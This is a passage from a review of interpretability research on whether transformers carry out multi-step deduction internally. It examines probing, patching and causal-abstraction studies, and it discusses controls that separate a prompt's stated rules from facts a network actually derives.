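Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked directly for values. They gave nine pretrained language models from 2024 short arithmetic problems and asked for written solutions. One type of problem includes a variable that the answer does not need, as in

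A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5; A = ?

The answer needs B but not C, and each takes one addition to compute. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, token position and layer, and recorded the best accuracy at any position before the written solution began. The table shows these accuracies in percent for five of the models.

| Model | B, needed | C, unneeded |
|---|---|---|
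| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8 | 64.4 |
| Yi1.5-34B | 40.8 | 27.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 27.2 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 29.9 | 22.0 |

At first, the probes could not read either value reliably. In Qwen2.5-7B, they read B with 100% accuracy once the written solution had begun, but their best accuracy for C during the solution was 23.7%. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model may use an efficient method that does not derive unneeded variables.

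The comparison with B weakens that interpretation. Before the written solution, C was only slightly less readable than B in most of the models, and in Qwen2.5-32B it was slightly more readable. The figure for C is therefore low mostly because these models compute little in advance, whether or not the answer needs the value. B also appears earlier in the problem, so the researchers have more positions at which a probe could succeed.

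Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In the main tests, three worked examples of the same form preceded each problem, so the model could have inferred that the third equation never matters. Replacing them with 50 randomly generated examples presumably made this much harder to infer, yet the accuracy for C in Qwen2.5-7B barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%. If the model had been skipping C because of the examples, the accuracy should have risen.

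The worked examples can nevertheless affect how much a model computes early. On similar problems without an unneeded variable, B could be read from Qwen2.5-7B with 50.5% accuracy before the model wrote a full solution, but with 69.1% accuracy when the examples showed only final answers. Both cases used the same kind of premises and question. The model seems to do more of the calculation in advance when it cannot write it out.

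An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), examined whether models reach their answers before or after they start writing out their reasoning. In the published version, no sum appears in both the probe's training data and its test data. Otherwise, a probe could learn to associate the digits 4 and 5 in an addition with the answer 9, even if the model never adds them.

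Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching on problems without unneeded variables. Replacing the activations at the equation B = 2 + 3 in the problem had almost no effect on the value of B that Qwen2.5-7B wrote later. Replacing the activations at the same equation in the written solution did change that value. The model hardly relied on whatever partial information about B existed before it wrote the solution. However, the written solution restates the equation before giving the result, so the model could do the addition again.

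### Routes that the answer leaves out

In path-finding, the unneeded results might be routes that a network works out but does not include in its answer. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on undirected graphs with two correct paths from start to goal and one or two decoy paths that lead elsewhere. The correct paths share only the start and goal, and the decoys share only the start with the correct paths.

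For problems the network solved, the researchers measured how much its activations before the answer revealed about the correct path it did not write, compared with a decoy. They compressed all these activations into one of 256 codes, gave each path a code, and calculated the mutual information between the two codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

| Path length | Training | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Accuracy |
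|---|---|---|---|
| 4 vertices | next token | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 vertices | several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| 6 vertices | next token | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 6 vertices | several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 0.85 |

A ratio above 1 means the activations contained more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the networks keep track of alternatives.

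The unused path reaches the goal, though, so it resembles a second proof of E and is not equivalent to H. Training also accepts either correct path, so a network that predicts the first vertex well has to give some probability to both. The decoys are closer to H because they start from the same vertex but do not lead to the goal. The networks contained relatively little information about the decoys, especially on short paths, which is evidence of selectivity.

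The layout makes this selectivity possible because the start is always vertex 1 and the goal is always vertex 2. The network therefore has the question from the beginning, even though the answer comes after the list of edges. However, the ratio does not show that information about decoys is absent. On short paths, the compression reduces an average of about 590,000 numbers to a single code, which may discard weaker signals.

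*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested a much larger model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, on graphs that offer two first moves with different rewards. The model only had to name the better move. Sion then examined whether the model's activations just before the answer revealed the route that would have followed the other move.

The first probe failed its preregistered test, and follow-up experiments revealed a flaw in the task. The second step had only two possible vertices, one on each branch. A control that predicted the vertex on the chosen branch and then picked the other one was right on both problems of a pair 81.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for a probe that predicted the unchosen vertex directly. A probe could therefore succeed on this task using only information about the chosen branch.

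A redesigned task used pairs of problems that differ in which of two vertices on the unchosen branch leads to a reward. The best move and the entire chosen branch stay the same. Both vertices appear in the prompt before the first difference between the problems, so the causal mask makes their vectors at those positions identical in both. A probe that compares these vectors with the vector at the answer position can succeed only if the answer position contains information about which vertex leads to the reward.

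The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. The same method identified the first vertex on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with 88.6% accuracy, and the continuation of that branch with 75.6%, so it can find such information. Sion warns that the model may still represent the unchosen route, either at other positions or in a form this probe could not read. When the changed lines came before the two vertices in the prompt, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 70.3%.

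### A test that varies the question

None of these studies changes a fact that matters only to an unneeded conclusion while also varying the question. Doing both would be a more decisive test. In the running example, changing F would not work because that also affects G and J. A test could instead replace the rule G→H with G∧M→H and state either the fact M or, in its place, a fact N that no rule uses. H would then follow only if the prompt states M, and every other conclusion would stay the same.

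Each version of the prompt can then ask about either E or H.

| Stated fact | Query E | Query H |
|---|---|---|
| M | provable; H follows but is not needed | provable |
| N | provable; H does not follow | not provable |

The experimenter would train a probe on many problems of this kind, using only prompts that ask about H, to predict whether H follows. The probe would read the vector at the end of the rule G∧M→H, so the facts and F→G must come before this rule for the causal mask to leave them visible. The experimenter would then apply the same probe, without further training, to prompts that ask about E. If the network derives H regardless of the question, the probe should give similar results for both queries. If the network derives only what the question needs, the probe should distinguish M from N only when the question is about H.

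This comparison requires the question to come first. If it comes last, the vectors at the rule are identical for both questions, and any differences can appear only at the final positions. The probe can then show only whether the network derives H before it reads the question.

The vector at the rule might also change only because the prompt mentions M. A second pair of prompts can test for this by replacing the fact F, so that G no longer follows and H is unprovable with or without M. If the probe still predicts that H follows whenever M is present, it is detecting the mention of M rather than the derivation of H.

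Patching can show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. In a prompt that states N and asks about H, the experimenter would replace the vector at the end of the rule with the corresponding vector from the matching prompt that states M. If the answer changes from "not provable" to "provable", the vector carries the conclusion. The same replacement should have no effect when the question is about E, even in an exhaustive network, because E does not depend on H.

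Accuracy can also help test whether a transformer derives unneeded facts. A network that derives every fact it can must store them all in its vectors, which takes up room, so extra branches like F→G→H might eventually make it less accurate on E. Longer prompts can also reduce accuracy for other reasons, such as making the right rules harder to find. The test should therefore compare these branches with others of the same size that start from a statement the prompt neither gives nor implies, since those add just as many rules but no derivable facts.

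If the derivable branches reduce accuracy more than the inert ones, the network is probably performing computation on them. Equal accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a network that derives every fact it can might have enough spare capacity to handle a few more without losing accuracy. The experimenter would need to increase the number of branches until accuracy began to fall, and combine the result with the probe's readings for H.

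## When a decoded premise graph is not evidence of inference

An analyst can recover a whole proof tree from a network that has inferred nothing, because the prompt already contains every rule in the tree. Some researchers who tried to recover the tree, rather than probing for single facts such as H, have nonetheless taken its presence as a sign that the network carried out the proof.

### Deleting the fact A

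In the running example, the prompt states A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E. A network that processes these rules has to record which premise goes with which conclusion, if only to distinguish D→E from E→D. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read the premise and conclusion of each rule, then writes a program that follows the recovered rules back from E until it reaches a fact. The program outputs the correct proof, the chain from A to E, but it did the deduction itself using rules decoded from the network.

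The researcher can also supply part of the decoded graph in less obvious ways. When every training prompt has a provable query, a probe trained to mark the rules in the proof can succeed by marking rules that lie on a path to the query. If the researcher gives the probe the statements in the tree and scores only how it orders them, the researcher has already supplied most of the tree.

Deleting the fact A exposes the problem. To keep the prompt the same length, we can put an unrelated fact N in its place.

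| | Facts A and F | Facts N and F |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | all eight | the same eight |
| Path from A to E in the premise graph | yes | yes |
| Closure | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, J | N, F, G, H |
| Is E provable? | yes | no |

A decoder that returns the chain from A to E for both prompts has recovered the premise graph. Its output cannot be evidence that the network derived B, C or D, because none of them follows from the premises in the second prompt.

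The network could still have used the rules even if the output were the same for both prompts. A backward chainer would go from E through D, C and B to A in both prompts before it could find that A is missing. Path merging could produce the rule A→E in both. But these computations establish only what depends on what, like the dependencies that probes found in *Physics of Language Models*. The decoded result is evidence that the network has derived a fact only if the result changes when the fact's support is removed.

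Some tasks do not allow this comparison. In the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues, the prompt always gives the root, so every vertex with a path from the root is also derivable. The probe that read chains from the register tokens could not have distinguished having such a path from being derivable.

### Reading a reasoning tree from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, tried to recover reasoning trees from attention alone. They tested their method, MechanisticProbe, on three tasks:

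- GPT-2, fine-tuned separately for each k from 1 to 8, had to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. The tree has the k smallest numbers as its leaves and the answer as its root.
- LLaMA, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, had to judge whether a statement follows from facts and rules in English. The problems came from a dataset called ProofWriter.
- LLaMA also answered school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), using about 1,000 examples that other researchers had annotated with reasoning trees.

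For the number task, the probe uses the attention from the last token to each number, averaged over the heads in each layer, so each number has a profile with one value per layer. For the English tasks, the probe combines the attention between the question and each statement into a similar profile, leaving out layers whose attention the model doesn't need.

MechanisticProbe then answers two questions about each item, whether it belongs to the tree and, if so, at what height. It finds the labelled profiles most similar to the new one and copies their label. Hou and colleagues chose this simple classifier to limit how much of the task the probe could learn by itself. They compared its F1 score F with the score F₀ that it gets from an untrained model of the same design:

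S = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention is no more informative than an untrained model's, and 1 means perfect recovery. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model and task | Correct answers | Selecting the items in the tree | Finding their height |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, 2nd smallest number | 99.4 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, 8th smallest number | 91.3 | 78.7 | 93.9 |
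| LLaMA, four worked examples, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95.1 | 44.8 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA, four worked examples, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86.1 | 9.4 | 80.3 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 100 | 17.3 | 94.4 |
| LLaMA, four worked examples, ARC, one step | 56.3 | 97.5 | 61.7 |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the models often reason step by step in accordance with the tree.

The objection about stated structure largely doesn't apply to the number task, since the list does not mark which numbers are smallest. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 solved none of these problems, and the selection scores were only 6 to 26. After fine-tuning, selection scores were already high in the early layers, while height scores became high only at layer 10 of 12. The scores also fell when the model failed. On lists of 64 numbers, accuracy dropped to about 15% as k rose to 32, and the height score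 reached zero when k was about 20.

This is also the only task on which Hou and colleagues intervened. Removing the 10% of attention heads that focused most narrowly on numbers of a particular rank reduced accuracy substantially. Removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions in the list made little difference. The model therefore needs the heads that respond to size. Any method of finding the k-th smallest number would need them too, so the result does not show that the model first selects k numbers and then picks one of them.

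The ProofWriter results are much weaker evidence. Hou and colleagues kept only proofs with at most one step, in which the lower level normally holds a fact, such as "Erin is cold", and the upper level a rule, such as "If someone is cold then they are rough". Finding a statement's height therefore mostly means telling facts from rules, which is possible from the wording alone. Replacing "Erin is cold" with "Erin is kind" would break the proof, but one sentence would still be a fact and the other a rule.

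The untrained baseline supports this reading in one case. When the prompt contained only two statements, the untrained model's attention also gave a perfect F1 score for height. An untrained model has inferred nothing, so the two levels must differ in some surface property, such as length or order. The formula above gives a normalised score of zero divided by zero in this case, although the paper lists it as 100.

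Selecting the right statements is closer to what a proof requires, but the probe scored low on this task. With 24 statements, its F1 score was 53.3 for LLaMA with worked examples and 48.4 for the untrained model. Even this small advantage might come from words that a statement shares with the question. The fine-tuned model answered every question correctly, yet its selection score was only 17.3, so the probe missed most of what the model used to answer. On ARC, by contrast, the probe selected the relevant statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA answered only 56.3% of the questions correctly.

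Hou and colleagues also compared scores and accuracy across 2,048 random samples of ProofWriter problems. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score and 0.27 with the selection score. Easier problems could raise both accuracy and the height score, so these correlations do not show that the model uses the tree. In another test, they negated a statement that the proof did not need, and the model's accuracy held up better on samples with high height scores. They did not test whether removing a fact the proof needed made the tree disappear.

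Hou and colleagues had good reason to exclude longer proofs, since they cannot tell in which order the model combines the statements. Given "Erin is cold" and two rules, one leading from cold to rough and the other from rough to white, a model can derive "Erin is rough" first or join the rules first. The ProofWriter results therefore do not show whether LLaMA chains step by step or merges paths. They show that LLaMA attends differently to facts and rules and, in short prompts, tends to attend more to relevant statements.

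### What the usual controls exclude

Researchers who probe language models have developed several controls against misleading results. Most of these controls address other problems, and a stated premise graph can pass them.

An untrained network, like the one Hou and colleagues used, shows how much of a signal comes from the text and architecture alone. But a network also has to learn to read rules, and training can teach it to store both ends of D→E at one position without teaching it to derive E. The premise graph would then be decodable from the trained network but not from the untrained one, even though neither had performed an inference.

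A related control trains the probe on the raw embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before the first layer, to rule out properties that the words carry by themselves. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, show how much word embeddings can contribute to a probe's accuracy. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed for the tense of the main verb. For one network, the probe was right 82.5% of the time when the network's training had started from pretrained word embeddings and 61.4% when it had started from random ones. Guessing would score 50%.

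In problems with arbitrary letters, the embedding of B contains no information about whether B follows, so this control should score no better than chance. A higher score would point to a clue in the data. But the embedding of D does not contain the rule D→E either, so a probe that reads rules from later layers also passes this control.

A probe may also learn the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, two kinds of probe had almost the same accuracy but differed in selectivity.

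| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The comparison can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could identify individual words more easily in the first layer.

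Other researchers have criticised the choice of control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike real language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but its random label never changes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on random labels. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

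A control has to preserve the clue that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore trains a second probe on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their shuffled counterparts.

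Neither kind of control shows that a probe is doing more than reading the premise graph. The rules change from prompt to prompt, so a probe that reads them correctly is not memorising letters. Shuffling the labels would also ruin its performance, so the probe would appear highly selective.

### Decodable information and used information

A network may not use a derived fact that a probe detects. Ravichander and colleagues tested this by making a property useless during training. In one version of their data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe still identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In a separate synthetic experiment, networks encoded properties well above chance even when the researchers had distributed them as random noise.

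In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove a property from a network's vectors and measure how its predictions change. They train a linear classifier to detect the property, delete the directions it relies on from the vectors, and train another classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

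The table shows results for BERT's final layer, in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
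| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can find, and it may delete correlated properties too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the deleted property and retrained its output layer. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, so losing that property was enough to explain most of the damage.

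Removing a rule also doesn't test whether the network uses derived facts. If an experimenter deletes the information that D→E is a rule, the network should fail to prove E whichever sound method it uses, because every such method needs that rule. The failure would show that the network uses the premise graph. To test whether it uses a derived fact, the experimenter has to delete the information that D follows while leaving all the rules readable.

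### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach that compares the network with a complete algorithm. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm, such as "D follows", to part of the network's activations, then replaces that part with its value from another prompt. This should change the network's answer exactly as changing the variable would change the algorithm's answer. The proportion of replacements that produce the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

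An alignment map transforms the activations into new coordinates, the experimenter makes the swap there, and the map's inverse transforms the activations back. The matching part therefore need not be a particular neuron or direction. Researchers usually train the map to make the swaps succeed, and most require it to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

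- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, if the activations still identify the whole input, a complex enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and set the activations so that the swap gives the required answer. The computation credited to the network then happens in the map. In the running example, one map could fit forward chaining and another could fit path merging equally well.

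The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names recur. With a complex map, Sutter and colleagues reached almost perfect accuracy on swaps in Pythia models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

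Linear maps followed the progress of training more closely and came near perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards linear maps for this reason but cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Testing on unfamiliar material gives some protection against this, since the complex map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

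Vompa and Tammet cite this result as an obstacle to tracing deduction with more powerful probes. Their own readout partly avoids the problem because it needs no trained classifier and targets provability rather than the presence of a rule. Provability still correlates with surface features, so a high score alone would not establish that the model performs inference.

The theorem does not undermine every causal test. In causal scrubbing, Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the unmodified outputs of attention heads between trees, so no trained map could have supplied the algorithm.

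### A target that can be found by elimination

"Before the Choice", Sion's study of routes that a model does not choose, shows how a probe can reconstruct its target from other information and how to prevent this. Sion rejected the first target, the end of the unchosen route, before measuring any activations, because in all 300 pilot problems it corresponded to the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

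The preregistered test used the second vertex of the unchosen route instead. The probe had to pick this vertex out of six candidates in both problems of a pair. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, about what random guessing would give, whereas a baseline using only features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even vertices named in the prompt. The probe had compared the model's activations with out-of-context vectors for the labels.

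Using vectors from the prompt itself made the labels readable but revealed the flaw described in the previous section. In a tree with the routes A→B→C and A→F→G, a probe that detects C as the second vertex of the chosen route can output G by elimination.

The redesigned task prevents this because the model's choice and the vectors for the two candidate vertices are identical in both problems of a pair, while the correct answer differs. A decoder that receives only this information must give the same answer to both problems, so it gets one wrong and its accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

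Sion also had to score each problem separately, with chance at 50%. The original plan counted a pair as a success if both answers were right and treated 25% as chance, but a decoder that always gives opposite answers to the two problems gets both right half the time, even if it has no information about which is which. The first run also failed a sensitivity check because the probe identified the first vertex on the chosen route 39.9% of the time, below the 80% the protocol required. With more training data and a different layer, the probe exceeded 80%.

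The near-chance accuracy reported earlier for the unchosen route, 0.521 (p = 0.18), comes from this repaired test. This result does not show that the information was absent. Sion did not run a planned follow-up with 600 new groups of problems because it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the effect if the true accuracy were about 0.52.

A positive result would not have proved inference either. The two prompts contain different rules, and the vector at the answer position could reflect that difference even if the model had not traced the route.

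### Separating stated structure from derived facts

If deleting fact A from the prompt leaves a decoder's output unchanged, the decoder reads only the premise graph. If the output changes, the decoder may still be detecting only whether the prompt states A. A better test varies both fact A and the rule that uses it, and keeps the rest of the running example unchanged.

| Stated fact | Rule that concludes B | Do B, C, D and E follow? |
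|---|---|---|
| A | A→B | yes |
| A | M→B | no |
| M | A→B | no |
| M | M→B | yes |

Each fact and each rule occurs equally often with both answers, so neither alone predicts the answer. If the network stores the fact and the rule as separate linear features, a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. Accuracy above 75% would therefore mean that the network has combined them. A more complex probe could combine them itself, which is another reason to keep the probe simple.

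The network might be detecting only that the same letter occurs twice. To rule this out, the experimenter can also replace B→C with N→C, where N is not a fact. B still follows in the same two cases, but C, D and E never do. The output of a probe for D should change when this later link is replaced, even though the fact still matches the first rule. Testing the probe on new letters, and on longer chains than it was trained on, would make it harder for the probe to succeed by memorising particular patterns.

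A decoder that predicts whole trees needs to be able to return no proof, and its score should include prompts for which that is the correct output. Otherwise it will produce a chain for every prompt, and a researcher who tests only provable queries will never see the false chains.

The rule K→E helps separate intermediate facts from the final answer. When K is the only supporting fact, E is provable but B, C and D are not. If a probe for D still classifies D as provable, it is probably detecting that the answer is yes.

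The same rule can be used to test whether the network uses D. In a prompt that states A but not K, the experimenter replaces the activations indicating that D follows with activations from a prompt where D does not follow. If the network relies on D, its answer about E should change from yes to no. If the prompt also states K, the answer should stay yes after the same replacement, because K provides a second proof of E.

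## What pretrained language models do with facts and rules in a prompt

The small networks that Brinkmann, Saparov, Vompa and their colleagues analysed were trained only on deduction or path-finding tasks. A pretrained language model usually has more layers, but it is trained to predict text of all kinds and uses the same layers for deduction as for everything else. The findings from small networks may therefore not apply to it. Most of the direct evidence on pretrained models comes from those with 4 to 27 billion parameters and from very short proofs.

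### Where each part of the prompt matters

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 20,000 pairs of short prompts. For example, one prompt states that A is true, B is false and C = (¬A or ¬B), then asks for C (the correct answer is "True"). The other prompt in each pair almost always differs only in its facts, which reverse the answer. The models had to reply with a single word, so they could not write out any steps.

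The dataset, PropLogic-MI, covers 11 rules of propositional logic, such as De Morgan's laws and double negation. In a one-hop problem, the model evaluates one expression from the stated facts. In a two-hop problem, it must first work out an intermediate variable and then combine it with another using "and" or "or". Each variable has only one definition, so the model never has to choose between competing rules such as D→E and K→E.

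The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered correctly, and the percentage of pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly.

| Model | Facts first, correct | Facts first, both correct | Expression first, correct | Expression first, both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 75.4 | 74.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 38.4 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
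| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 35.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

Chen and colleagues analysed only the pairs in which both answers were correct. This is reasonable for a study of successful reasoning, but it excludes more than half of the pairs for Llama and Mistral. Random guessing would get both answers right in a quarter of pairs, so some of the pairs they kept may be lucky guesses.

The researchers then tested at which layers each part of the prompt matters. One layer at a time, they replaced the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network at the tokens of the facts, the expression or the query with an average over the whole prompt. They measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the correct answer.

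In all four models, the facts had their effect mainly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers. The order was the same when the expression came first, although the three stages moved closer together. Two-hop problems spread the later stages over more layers. Because the stages overlap, Chen and colleagues rely on their relative order rather than on fixed boundaries.

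### Why this is not an order of inferences

An inference combines the facts, rules and queries in a prompt. In the running example, a network that chains forward uses A→B before B→C. Disrupting all the rules together, as this experiment does with the expressions, cannot show which rule the network used first.

Forward and backward chaining could both produce the observed pattern. A network that chains backward starts from E, but some layer still has to combine "A" with "true" at the fact's own tokens before other positions can read the fact. Once those positions have copied it, disrupting the original tokens does less damage. The early effect of the facts may therefore reflect only when the network encodes and copies them.

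This is especially clear in prompts that put the expression first, where the causal mask prevents the expression's tokens from attending to the facts that follow. The middle layers therefore cannot evaluate the expression at those tokens and can only prepare it for later positions to use.

The models also continue to use the facts after the early layers. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues took the prompt with altered facts and restored the original activations at the truth values. Doing this in late layers still moved the answer towards the original one. The effect increased with problem difficulty, with a correlation that averaged 0.449 across the models and prompt orders.

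To determine the order in which a model makes inferences, researchers have to track an intermediate result. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Biran and colleagues that did this with models answering two-hop questions from memorised facts. Early layers identified the intermediate entity and later layers used it. Some answers were wrong because the model identified the entity too late, and the researchers could correct such errors by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one. This suggests that the second step depends on the first when a model recalls facts, but the experiment did not test facts given in the prompt.

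### Why two hops are too few

The number of layers would not show whether the model uses stepwise chaining or path merging either, because the predicted numbers are nearly the same for such short proofs. The table uses the earlier layer-count predictions for one-premise rules, which are δ rounds for chaining and ⌈log₂ δ⌉ for merging.

| Number of hops | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise chaining | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
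| Path merging | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Going from one hop to two adds one stage under either method. The total stage counts differ, but they are hard to compare with a model's layer count because one stage may take several layers, and the model also needs an unknown number of layers to read the prompt and produce the answer. The predicted increases first diverge between two hops and four, where chaining needs two more stages and merging needs one more. From two hops to eight, chaining needs six more stages and merging needs two more.

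### A circuit for a single inference

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies individual attention heads in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In a typical problem, the model is given the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", along with the facts that A and D are true and B is false, and must find the truth value of C. After four or six worked examples, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true".

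The analysis concerns the first token of that proof, "A". The model has to find the right rule and the right fact before writing anything. Mistral's complete proofs were correct on about 70% of problems with "or", and Gemma-2-9B's on 83%. Gemma-2-27B's were correct on 86% of problems with either "and" or "or".

In Gemma-2-9B, four groups of heads do most of the work. One head from each group illustrates the sequence:

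1. In layer 19, a head at the query puts more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the relevant rule.
2. In layer 23, a head moves this information from the query to the last position of the prompt.
3. In layer 26, a head at the last position puts about 60% of its attention on the sentence that states the relevant fact.
4. In layer 30, a head puts about 80% of its attention on the letter that the model should write.

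To test whether these heads are sufficient, Hong and colleagues kept 13 of them unchanged and replaced the outputs of all other heads with those from a prompt that asks about E. The model retained 94% of its preference for the right letter over the letter that answers the other question. Removing any one of the four groups made the model lose most of that preference or favour the wrong letter. These results are strong evidence for the circuit, which resembles one step of backward chaining, from the query to a rule and from the rule to a fact.

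Hong and colleagues' finding that the model locates the rule before it selects the fact need not contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because the two studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues disrupted the tokens where each part of the prompt appears, while Hong and colleagues traced when the query and the last position read from those tokens. The results can both hold if the model encodes a fact in an early layer and retrieves it much later.

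Hong and colleagues also conclude that the models are "lazy", meaning that they do little with the facts and rules until they reach the query. If so, pretrained models do not derive every possible conclusion in advance. The main experiment cannot establish this, because it compares two prompts that differ only in the query. The causal mask makes all activations before the query identical in both prompts, so the comparison would miss any conclusions the model had already derived there.

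In further tests, the researchers swapped the truth values of the facts or the positions of the rules. The effects were strongest in the heads that should handle facts and rules, respectively. That supports the circuit, but the model has to name the relevant fact in its proof, so it would need to go back to the facts even if it had already computed that C is true.

A circuit found in one model is only a rough guide to how another model performs the same inference. Three-layer transformers that Hong and colleagues trained on the same task reached nearly perfect accuracy, but their heads had less distinct roles than those in the pretrained models, and a linear probe could already decode part of the answer after the second layer. Among the pretrained models, Gemma-2-27B had the same four groups of heads as the 9B model, but some of its fact-processing heads influenced the output directly, without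 going through the decision heads.

### Separating a condition from an answer

An attention head can attend to the right fact without computing anything from it. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) isolated a computed result using the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". It tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages.

In the key comparison, "dog" and "cat" are swapped in the rule but the number stays above 5, so the condition is still true but the correct answer changes from "dog" to "cat". The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the swapped prompt into the original one. The model should still output "dog" if that activation represents the truth of the condition, but "cat" if it represents the answer word.

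In the English test, Gemma-3-4B still answered "dog" after replacements in layers 20 to 22, but switched to "cat" almost every time after replacements in layer 23 or later. Replacing the activation in the earlier layers with one from a prompt where the condition was false did change the answer. The same separation met the researchers' criterion in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and narrowly missed it in the other.

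The prompt does not state whether the condition holds, so the model must have computed the result that its middle layers represent. This is better evidence of inference than recovering a rule already in the prompt. In Gemma-3-4B, the separation also held for other conditions, such as different thresholds and membership in a set. However, each prompt contains only one rule to apply, so the experiment does not show how a model would use the result in later steps of a longer proof.

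Thavarasa and Sukumar also trained a map to find a general mechanism for choosing between the two outputs. It switched "dog" and "cat" perfectly in held-out examples but had almost no effect on "fox" and "owl", so it had found something specific to the original words. Testing only on "dog" and "cat" would have wrongly suggested a general mechanism, the kind of error Sutter and colleagues warn about in their work on alignment maps.

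*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) describes a circuit for syllogisms that works across different subject matter. However, the circuit does not consist of general logical operations, and heads that encode common-sense knowledge partly interfere with it.

### Longer chains of family relations

Longer chains could in principle distinguish chaining from merging. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relations. In one two-relation story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with one word, "daughter".

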